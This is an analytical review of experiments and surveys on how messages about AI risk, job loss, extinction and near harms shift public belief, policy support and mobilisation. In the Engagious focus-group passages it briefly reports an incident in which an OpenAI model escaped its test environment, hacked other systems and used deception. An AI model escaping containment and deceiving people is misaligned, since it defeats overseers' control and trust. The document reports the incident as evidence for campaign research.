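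According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss than forecasts with distant ones. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy preferences.

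UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) begins by reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. That conflicts with the study's abstract and with a later passage in the release, which reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest people may have found the distant date more credible. Participants came to expect automation somewhat sooner after reading a forecast. They seem to have accepted part of the information without concluding that government should do more.

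The study could have missed small effects on policy views. If the groups were equal in size, a comparison of all three forecasts with the control group had about a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The forecasts also concerned jobs, and people might respond differently to a predicted date for superintelligence. A forecast of powerful AI by 2026 may also have sounded less plausible in early 2024 than a similarly short forecast would now.

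Still, a demand effect does not easily explain the pattern, because participants who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have reported more support for the policies as well as more worry.

### Wanting something done

In a larger experiment, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, did find that views on the role of government shifted. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement predicting that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promising to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement promising to promote the technology, or a balanced one promising both. A control group read no statement.

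In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points (about 0.14 standard deviations), and the balanced one raised it by 4.0 points. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view in their own words, as one would expect if it had made job losses come to mind more easily.

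Battiston and colleagues also asked people which of nine policies they preferred. The choice of statement had a less consistent effect on these preferences than on agreement that politicians should intervene. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education policies, and by similar amounts. Reading about AI's effects on the economy may have been enough to raise support for these policies, regardless of the statement's outlook. The outlook did matter for some measures. Support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, and the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for tax credits for innovation by between three and four points.

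The pessimistic and optimistic statements each had the most influence on people who had started out with the opposite opinion of the technology, which narrowed the gap between people with favourable and unfavourable views. This suggests that people are not yet so divided over AI's economic effects that they automatically reject the other side's arguments.

Johanna's experiment is the main evidence that a text on existential risk can raise support for a specific institution. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. The frightening article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

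The messages differed in what they told people about a remedy, which helps reconcile these results. Menon and Zhang's forecasts described a problem, while Battiston and colleagues' statements ended with a promise of policies and Johanna's hopeful article covered ways of reducing the risk. In Johanna's data, people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, which may partly explain why the hopeful article did well. However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who already liked regulation may simply have been more optimistic about it. And the frightening article raised support for the agency without describing any ways of reducing the risk.

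Information about a threat from AI may also change support more for policies that address that threat directly. Battiston and colleagues cite a study by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. People may see a basic income as a response to poverty in general rather than to AI. But Menon and Zhang also found no change in support for limits on automation, which address the threat they described about as directly as any policy could.

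### How much room is left

A message cannot add much support for a policy that nearly everyone already favours. In July 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of 1,690 US adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Even a message that won over everyone else could add only 11 percentage points.

A message that wins over a fifth of the people who don't yet support a policy, and loses no existing supporters, would add about two percentage points where support starts at 89% and about seven where it starts at 64%, close to what Battiston and colleagues found for intervention in general. It would add 16 points where only 21% choose the policy, as with the AI Policy Institute's choice between a temporary ban and mandatory standards.

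Large majorities also lose more support when a message backfires. If the same message put off just one supporter in twenty, a majority of 89% would lose more than four points and end up smaller than before.

The limited room for support to rise is therefore a good explanation for small effects on support for testing and independent review, but it would be a poor explanation for a small effect on support for a ban on superintelligence when people could choose standards instead. None of the studies described here offered people that choice after they had read about the danger. An experiment that did so would be more useful to campaigners than another test of whether people favour safety.

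In a trial run for *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents representing simulated people discussed rules for groups of AI systems and agreed on a text at the earliest opportunity. The researchers then had later groups divide a fixed budget among four AI safety priorities, which forced them to choose between priorities. When 746 real people took part, they changed their policy views after discussing the budget with AI agents, but changed them less when an agent spoke on their behalf. The study tests discussion as a whole, not the effect of any particular fact or argument, and moving money between safety priorities is different from wanting stricter rules. But it suggests that people's views about what to do are easier to change than an 89% majority implies.

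Views also had little room to move in two small randomised experiments on international cooperation, with 39 and 40 Americans. In the first, participants answered questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and the questions continued until most concluded that nobody should have it. In the second, participants imagined being the US president and decided whether to launch a pre-emptive strike on China after a breakthrough in AI. Nine in ten conservatives and two in ten liberals authorised the strike, yet the two groups held similar views on cooperation.

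Neither exercise significantly changed those views. Average agreement that no single country should have sole control was already above six on a seven-point scale, which left little room for it to rise. Most people would probably say the same about almost any powerful technology. The samples were also far too small. With 40 people randomly split into two equal groups, an effect must be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is roughly four times the likely effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. These trials are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with an effect large enough to be useful to campaigners.

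### What scientists agree on

Climate campaigners have long told people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The reasoning, known as the gateway belief model, is that people who learn of this agreement will accept the science, then worry, then support action. AI campaigners rely on a similar chain from belief to policy support, but researchers have tested the climate version much more thoroughly.

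*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) involved 10,527 people who were recruited online and were more educated than average. Before reading anything, they underestimated the scientific agreement by about 12 percentage points. Telling them that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised their own belief in climate change and its human causes by only 0.06 to 0.10, and their worry by about 0.05. The researchers found no direct effect on support for public action. Earlier American experiments had found one, but a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) found that climate messages did not change support for action.

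At most about a fifth of the message's effect on what people thought scientists believe carried over to their own beliefs. If another fifth carried over to policy support, the message would have worked as intended at every step but changed support by only 0.02 standard deviations. The study's margin of error was about 0.05, so even with ten thousand participants, an effect that small would have been indistinguishable from zero.

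*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that tested messages about scientific agreement on beneficial AI. People who saw the messages perceived more agreement, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, and through these with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. Hope mattered more among people who thought scientists work together effectively, while beliefs mattered more among those who doubted it. Because the messages were positive and the outcome was support for research, the findings are more useful to AI companies seeking goodwill than to campaigners seeking a ban.

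Campaigners would find it hard to copy the message that climate scientists agree about warming, because AI researchers do not agree in the same way about extinction. In the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, researchers gave a median extinction risk of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Campaigners and their opponents could both cite that median truthfully, with one side saying that half of the researchers put the risk at 5% or more and the other that half put it at 5% or less.

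Warnings from prominent people have a similar weakness. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 whose participants registered their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

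The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect", but without a control group it cannot separate the effect of the incident from that of other changes to the script. For example, the second version also acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction. If the incident did make the difference, it mainly changed people's beliefs, since support for the firm's six policies had not depended on worry.

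### The effects side by side

The table shows the measured effects on belief or worry alongside those on policy. A dash means the study's published account does not report the effect for that step.

| Study and message | Control group | Belief or worry | Policy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi: headlines on extinction | Yes | AI's capability to cause a catastrophe: up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | – |
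| Johanna: articles on existential risk | Yes | Highest rating of extinction risk: 9% after the frightening article, 2% without | Higher support for a federal regulator after all three articles |
| Menon and Zhang: dates for job-replacing AI | Yes | Higher concern about unemployment, all dates combined | No significant change |
| Battiston and colleagues: pessimistic statement on jobs | Yes | Mentions of job losses: up 12.1 points | Politicians should intervene: up 6.7 points; little clear shift toward specific policies |
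| Two small trials on international cooperation | Not specified | – | No significant change |
| Otto, on Georgiadis's study: articles and videos | No | Average estimate of extinction risk: 13.5% to 20.3% | – |
| Existential Risk Observatory: articles and videos | No | Concern: up 0.7 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 | – |
| Kestin and Soares: talk and discussion | No | Average estimate of existential risk: 50.5% to 56.9% | – |
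| Wilson: three-minute texts | No | 79% said their concern had increased | About 80% said their support for regulation had increased |
| *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* | Yes | Belief: up 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations; worry: up about 0.05 | No direct effect found |

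## Which harms move people, and whether they act

Campaigners who want the public to demand limits on superintelligence disagree about which danger to talk about. Some would speak plainly about extinction, since preventing it is the purpose of the limits. Others would start with jobs, children and data centres, which people already care about, and hope that this concern leads to rules that also cover superintelligence.

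The experiments described so far mostly measured beliefs and policy support, but this dispute is about mobilisation, or getting people to act on a view. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects, the British research group Social Change Lab describes a "mobilization gap" in which majorities tell pollsters they are worried about AI, yet few people join campaigns or demonstrate.

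### The case for starting close to home

Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues made a detailed case for near harms in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement, and they blame three psychological barriers:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so that they cling to the worldview they already have. A message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it.
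- **Underestimating exponential growth.** A scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic to people who expect steady change.
- **Lack of personal reference.** People engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring this from research on other subjects, without direct experimental evidence about AI. The first barrier, that people dismiss reminders of death, fits poorly with the experiments on belief, in which headlines and articles about extinction raised perceived risk. The barrier could still matter later, since someone can accept that a danger is real and then prefer not to think about it.

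The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war, is an awkward case for the argument, because the paper lists it among films that mobilised the public. The paper responds that nuclear war was not abstract to that audience, because nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and millions of people remembered the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about losing control of AI should become more effective once people have seen it happen on a small scale.

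The paper also uses Google searches as a rough measure of public interest. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when scientists and company leaders signed a statement on the risk, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots. This single episode suggests that a story about one family can make people curious about regulation after years of warnings about risks to everyone had failed to do so. The paper cautions, however, that search patterns are volatile and may not predict sustained mobilisation.

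### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They compared six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the 18 messages at random and asked for the most and least compelling.

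Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This technique, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain a clear last place. But a message can gain only when another loses, so the ranking doesn't show how many of the 18 messages, if any, would persuade people to act.

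The scores can also make a small difference look large. Suppose a message about jobs would get 6% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 5%. If nearly everyone can tell that the jobs message is slightly stronger, it will win nearly every comparison, even though it would get only one more person in a hundred to sign.

Respondents in the test also did not have to act. They judged which messages were compelling, and the study treated those judgements as a measure of the messages' power to mobilise people. The study's focus groups give a reason to doubt this. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore be one that people worry about without taking political action.

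Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. The authors conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it, but a different set of extinction messages might have scored better.

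### What a score of 14 means

Social Change Lab's trial of March 2026 came closer to measuring mobilisation. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, the preregistered, randomised trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

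The essay does not explain how Social Change Lab built the index, but environmental harm's score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the strongest harm to 100 and scaled the others against it. The meaning of the scores would then depend on what counts as zero. The last figure cannot mean that 14% of people were willing to act, because environmental harm would then have moved every reader.

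If zero on the index stands for people who read about no harm, extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm, but both effects could be large or small. If reading about environmental harm made an extra 20% of people willing to act, reading about extinction did so for about 3%. If the first figure was 2%, the second was about 0.3%, and the choice of harm hardly matters. If the index instead combines several measures or rankings, a score of 14 may not correspond to any fraction of an effect. The score doesn't show in any of these cases that extinction messages discourage people from acting.

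The trial also recorded a real action, as Social Change Lab had planned in its proposal. Over a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation. That is impressive for a survey, although signing at the end of one takes far less effort than going to a protest. The essay gives only the total across all the harms in the trial, and it does not report how many people would have signed without reading anything.

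The proposal planned for eight groups. If the final trial had eight groups of equal size, each contained about 430 people, and the margin of error on the difference in signing rates between any two was about six percentage points. People who read about extinction could have signed almost as often as everyone else, or much less often. Even if none of them had signed, an average rate of about 29% in the other seven groups would have brought the total to a quarter. The signing rate for each harm would measure mobilisation better than the index does.

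Extinction ranked last in both this trial and the American message test, which used different methods, so its low rank is credible. It is less clear which harm should replace it, because jobs ranked first in the American test, which included no environmental messages, but well behind environmental harm in Britain. A campaign planner could reasonably conclude that extinction is a weak opening for a general audience, but not that any one near-term harm is the best opening everywhere.

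### Marches, petitions and anger

According to the essay, the same pattern appears outside the trial. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre near a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project was dropped.

These cases differ in more than the harm involved. Signing a petition is easier than travelling to a march, and the Pennsylvanians had a specific project to stop and local officials who could stop it. No single decision could have given the PauseAI marchers in London what they asked for. The contrast may therefore be due as much to the advantage of a winnable local demand as to the weakness of extinction as a campaign subject.

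Britons sign petitions about AI's environmental effects. Pownall's petition, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, asks the government to consult the public on how data centres affect wildlife, water, energy and local communities. It passed 10,000 signatures within three days of its publication on 26 October 2026 and had nearly 29,000 by late November. But it asks only for a consultation, which is easier to support than a ban.

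According to the essay, anger was the only emotion in Social Change Lab's trial that predicted action. People were also more likely to act when the harm was happening now and when it affected others they felt responsible for. Data centres fit this description well because residents can see the building site, name the company and picture their neighbours' bills.

Anger can predict action without causing it, because people who are already inclined to protest may also be quicker to get angry. *Engaging through enraging* notes that anger about climate change is associated with climate action, but finds limited evidence that one causes the other. Anger is also not the only possible motive. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) covers an experiment that tested 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents, with results that, as the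 headline indicates, favoured positive messages.

If anger does cause action, extinction messages could perhaps use it too. They could describe companies that openly acknowledge a risk to everyone's life and carry on without asking anyone's permission, rather than an impersonal catastrophe that gives readers nobody to be angry with. Campaigners should test that version before they give up on extinction as a subject.

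### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics also fear that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments mainly to test this "distraction hypothesis". If it were true, people who read headlines about extinction would have rated present harms as less serious than the control group did.

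Headlines about extinction mostly did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment found a smaller rise, which could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested.

The one worrying result came from the second experiment, where participants who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, found no such drop. However, half of the participants in the second experiment were British, while everyone in the third was American, so the third experiment could have missed a distraction effect confined to Britain.

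The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports Gilardi's conclusion that public debate should not be "either-or". The evidence supports this for individual readers. However, the experiments could not test whether extinction risk takes newspaper space or legislators' time away from present harms, and both are more limited than a reader's capacity for worry.

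Another result helps explain why extinction is hard to campaign on. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact if they occurred. They may not have meant that the two are equally bad, since a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate extinction far above misinformation. But if their answers reflect how they weigh the harms, it makes sense for them to worry more about the harms they think are more likely. Telling them again that extinction would be terrible would then add little, because what they would need is a reason to think it could happen.

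Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development. The main text of their article reports no results for this measure, so their published findings cover worry but not action.

### A danger that has already happened

Engagious's focus groups suggest what such a reason might be. The firm tested a script that combined both camps' messages, starting with present problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to catastrophic risks and ending with specific government measures. Talking about familiar problems was expected to earn the credibility needed to talk about unfamiliar ones.

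That order was not enough in the first round. The script worked much better once the firm replaced the warnings from industry leaders with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped. The staff had not foreseen needing an example of actual harm. The result is promising, but there was no control group to measure the effect of the change.

It is still an important lead, because the incident has features of both sides of the dispute. It had already happened, as near harms have, but it was about AI escaping control. Participants did not need a personal connection to it. Of the three psychological barriers, the incident did most to remove the sense that the danger was unreal, which may have been the main obstacle for these groups. This is to be expected from the paper's explanation for *The Day After*. Tests from 2025 may therefore understate how well warnings about loss of control work now.

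The groups also reacted to how the remedy was worded. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific interventions but disliked "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey rules or that government could enforce them. Some conservative men worried that American limits would not bind China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. That is encouraging for supporters of a superintelligence treaty, but Engagious does not give the number of participants, and focus groups are too small to show how common a view is.

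The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that researches how to communicate about social issues, gives advice that does not fully agree with either camp. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message, shown for at least 30 seconds, before answering questions that measured their understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent harm. A control group answered the questions without reading a message.

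All the messages were about bias in AI, so the experiments cannot show whether bias mobilises people more than extinction does. They also ended only a few months after ChatGPT was released. In its summary, the FrameWorks Institute recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and toward explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. Campaigners who want to make people angry at AI companies would be doing roughly the opposite.

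A pilot survey for the same project suggests that explaining present harms may conflict with warning about superintelligence. The researchers gave each of 250 people one of five short definitions of AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. The two most effective definitions helped people understand AI this way and focus less on it as sentient or conscious. That understanding is useful for explaining how a biased dataset leads to a biased decision. It may also make losing control of AI harder to imagine, though the pilot did not test this. An AI could be dangerous without being conscious, but many readers may not separate the two ideas.

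### The case for bluntness

Those who prefer to talk openly about superintelligence, as Soares did at Harvard, can accept that extinction ranks last and still think it is the right message. Their case has three main parts.

A movement does not need the average person. In a country of 50 million adults, a message that moved one in a thousand to march would bring out 50,000 people, even if it bored or annoyed most of the others. Average scores like those in the two message tests can miss such a minority. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger drew many people in the AI safety community to the cause, although they think those people are unusual. PauseAI's crowd of 300 suggests that the minority was still very small in early 2026, or that nobody had yet found a good way to reach it.

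Officials may also respond differently from the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used catastrophic risk to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The essay therefore recommends near harms for mobilising the public but not for every audience. Backing measures publicly is easier for a parliamentarian than voting for a restrictive law, so this success does not yet show that direct persuasion can replace public pressure.

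The objection that campaigners against near harms find hardest to answer is that their campaigns could succeed without stopping anyone from building a superintelligence. People who are angry about chatbots and children may demand age limits, and people who fear for their jobs may demand retraining or a tax on robots. Residents who oppose a data centre may be satisfied when the company builds it elsewhere. The experiments on job loss give this objection some support. Battiston and colleagues found that people given a pessimistic statement were more favourable to taxing robots than people given an optimistic one.

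Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stop at parental controls or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without giving government any new capacity. They agree with Leicht that campaigners should not build a movement narrowly focused on AI safety, and propose a broader one. But Leicht also warns that other causes can take over such a movement, and one that begins with jobs, children and mental health would give them more opportunities to do so.

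Whether near-harm campaigns lead to the wrong laws depends on which laws are needed. Trippenbach and colleagues want testing before release, independent audits, liability and transparency. A campaign about chatbots and children could be a good way to get those measures, but getting them could be a setback if only a ban on superintelligence would be enough. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a temporary ban on more powerful AI loses most of its support when the alternative is mandatory standards rather than no regulation. A successful campaign for standards would make them the real alternative, which could reduce support for a ban.

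### Whether concern carries over

Campaigners who focus on near harms but also want limits on superintelligence need some of the pressure they create to carry over to those limits. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls this carry-over the least proven part of the argument, and Trippenbach and colleagues say it will not happen automatically.

How much has to carry over depends on how much better near harms mobilise people. Suppose that for the same money, a near-harm campaign mobilises *N* people and an extinction campaign mobilises *E*. If a fraction *c* of the first group goes on to demand limits on superintelligence, and everyone in the second group does so from the start, the near-harm campaign produces more pressure for those limits when

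*c* > *E* / *N*

If Social Change Lab's scores were proportional to the number of people mobilised, a campaign on environmental harm would need 14% of its supporters to carry over to match one that starts with extinction. The figure would be 24% for job loss and 37% for relationships. But if the scores exaggerate the gap, and 28% of people would sign a petition after reading about environmental harm and 24% after reading about extinction, 86% would have to carry over, and starting with extinction would almost certainly be better. The choice of which harm to start with therefore depends heavily on how the index works.

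There is little evidence on *c* itself. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential risks and answers about immediate ones formed two separate clusters, which suggests that people see them as separate worries. Both can still rise together, as they did in the first experiment when extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harms. Near-harm campaigners need the reverse effect, in which attention to present harms raises concern about existential ones. One group in these experiments read headlines about present harms and then rated existential risks, so the data could provide an early test, but Hoes and Gilardi do not discuss that comparison in the article.

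Past campaigns give mixed guidance. Trippenbach and colleagues point to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one lasting agenda. The essay also cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and a coroner's finding that harmful online content had contributed to it. The government later extended the Act beyond its original target to cover AI chatbots, but the harm was similar, since chatbots can also expose children and other users to damaging content. Extending it to the development of superintelligence would be a much bigger step.

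The concern also spread in both examples, and a fair test would include cases in which it did not. Activists persuaded San Francisco and other cities to ban facial recognition technology, but Social Change Lab's assessment, published in Waging Nonviolence (2025), was that such efforts had stayed local, addressed specific harms and not yet joined into a wider movement. There were signs of change by the following year. A report by the charity IPPR, covered in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *UK government risks public backlash unless it can show who benefits*, described a growing coalition against AI that included protests over extreme risks, copyright disputes and children's safety, though people who oppose AI for such different reasons may not want the same law.

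Concern about one AI harm seems more likely to lead to action on others by creating legal tools than by making people worry about those other harms. In polling published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 74% agreed that chatbots should be tested before release for risks such as increased suicidal thoughts. A government that set up such testing would gain inspectors, reporting channels and perhaps the power to block a product. It could later add tests for dangerous capabilities.

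But a law about chatbots would probably apply when a company offers one to the public. A superintelligence could be dangerous earlier, while its developer was still training it or using it internally, so legislators would have to extend the law to cover those stages. The people who had campaigned for safer chatbots might not object, but they would have no particular reason to push for the extension.

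A better experiment could measure much of this directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about a near harm, extinction, a real incident of lost control, or a near harm followed by an explanation of how it connects to superintelligence. A control group would read something unrelated to AI. Participants would then choose between a chatbot law, general safety standards, a ban on superintelligence and no new law, and could sign a real petition for their choice. Counting signatures for the ban separately would show whether near-harm messages increase support for it or draw people toward other options.

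The experiment would need to be large. If 10% of the control group signed for a ban, detecting a rise to 13% would take about 1,800 people per group, or roughly 9,000 in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Contacting the same people months later would show whether those who first acted on a near harm had moved on to superintelligence.

Campaigners could also run such tests outside surveys. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial of social media messages, run with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and involving over 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. An AI campaign could randomise invitations to a local meeting on superintelligence, opening some with extinction and others with jobs or a data centre, and count how many people turn up in response to each version.

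## What happens when people hear the other side

Nearly all the experiments on AI danger described so far gave people one message, with no opposing argument, and then asked for their views. Public debates are seldom so one-sided. A campaign that starts to win gives its opponents a reason to pay for a reply, and many voters will hear that reply before a legislature acts. Comparing a message's readers with a control group measures the message's effect on its own. That effect may be much smaller when people have already heard both sides.

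When Dana, the invented respondent, read only the first half of a news story, the chance that Dana would support a halt to work on superintelligence rose from 37% to 71%. Suppose Dana now reads the whole story and accepts both the engineer's warning and the senator's reply. Both are fresh, so they take up two of the three reasons that come to mind, and they offset each other. The third reason, drawn from Dana's seven older ones, decides the answer. Three of those seven favour a halt, so the chance of support is three in seven, or 43%. An experimenter who showed people like Dana only the first half would report a gain of 34 percentage points, though the whole story raises support by only about six.

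Hearing both sides brought Dana back to roughly the starting point rather than to an even split. Someone who began with four reasons for a halt and three against would go from 63% to 57%. If real debates work this way, they mostly restore people's earlier leanings, and on AI most people lean toward caution.

### Strong frames and weak ones

The best-known work on this is *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007). They ran experiments with American adults and students on a proposal to limit urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first asked other people how persuasive various frames were and classed the persuasive ones as strong. On urban growth, the strong frames were preserving open space, which favoured limits, and economic cost, which weighed against them. The idea that limits would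 build closer communities was a weak frame. Participants then read different combinations of frames.

A strong frame moved opinion when people read it alone. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to leave opinion close to where it would have been if people had read neither. A strong frame outweighed a weak one, and repeating the weak one made little difference. A weak frame could even push people toward the other side when they read it next to a strong one.

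These results imply that a well-funded campaign with a weak message may lose to a poorly funded one with a strong message. The strong message need not be true, because "strong" only means that people find a frame persuasive. Using these results to predict the winner of a debate about superintelligence would also require first measuring how persuasive people find each side.

### How far each side moves people alone

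In an American survey experiment in May 2024, one group read a mock news article about how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another group read an article of similar length about the harm AI could do in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the favourable article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.80.

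The unfavourable article also raised people's rating of the importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points and made them agree more strongly that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI. The favourable article made people more optimistic but had no clear effect on either answer.

The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group. They ended up with 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, over a third of the people assigned an article were missing from the results, and those who remained may have differed from the control group in ways that affected their answers. This doesn't easily explain why the two articles moved people in opposite directions, since the researchers applied the same rule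 to both.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy and helps monitor the environment, and others read that it uses as much electricity as whole countries. Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the control group's average was 8.5. The favourable text raised the average rating by about 21 points, and the unfavourable text lowered it by about 29.

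With either text, support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies moved only about a fifth as far as belief did. On another scale from −100 to 100, the unfavourable text raised support by 5.4 points and the favourable one lowered it by 4.2. Even these small shifts are uncertain. The researchers tested only for an effect in the direction they had predicted, which makes a statistically significant result easier to get. The rise was significant on that test, but the fall was not. On the usual two-sided test, the rise would have narrowly missed significance too.

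The favourable text had a much larger effect on support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems, which rose by 15 points, probably because the text had described how AI makes buildings more efficient. Industry campaigners may therefore find it easier to win support for something they want, such as a subsidy, than to turn people against rules. Participants responded in almost the same way whether they thought the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

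In both experiments, warnings shifted people's views more than reassurance did. That would give campaigners for regulation an advantage if people heard both messages. But neither experiment was about superintelligence, and an article on AI in schools doesn't address most of the argument about losing control of AI.

### Putting the two messages together

One AI experiment did present both sides together. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020. One group read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems. A second read a sentence about its dangers, which ended with the possibility that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both, and a fourth read neither. The researchers combined answers about developing, funding and banning AI into a 0-to-4 score of support for AI.

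| What people read | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Benefits only | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Dangers only | 2.41 |

Support among people who read both the benefits sentence and the dangers sentence fell between the levels for those who read only one. Neither sentence had a detectable effect alone, so this result may not mean that the two partly cancelled. The only statistically significant difference was between the benefits group and the dangers group, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was larger when the sentences came with pictures. Support averaged 2.70 among people who saw the benefits sentence with images of Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 among those who saw the dangers sentence with a Terminator robot and other film villains.

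AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a less formal test from 2024 that dealt directly with existential risk. The research group, which studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of 11 arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate.

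In the first round, counter-arguments appeared under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it often still called the argument fairly compelling. The researchers then removed the counter-arguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

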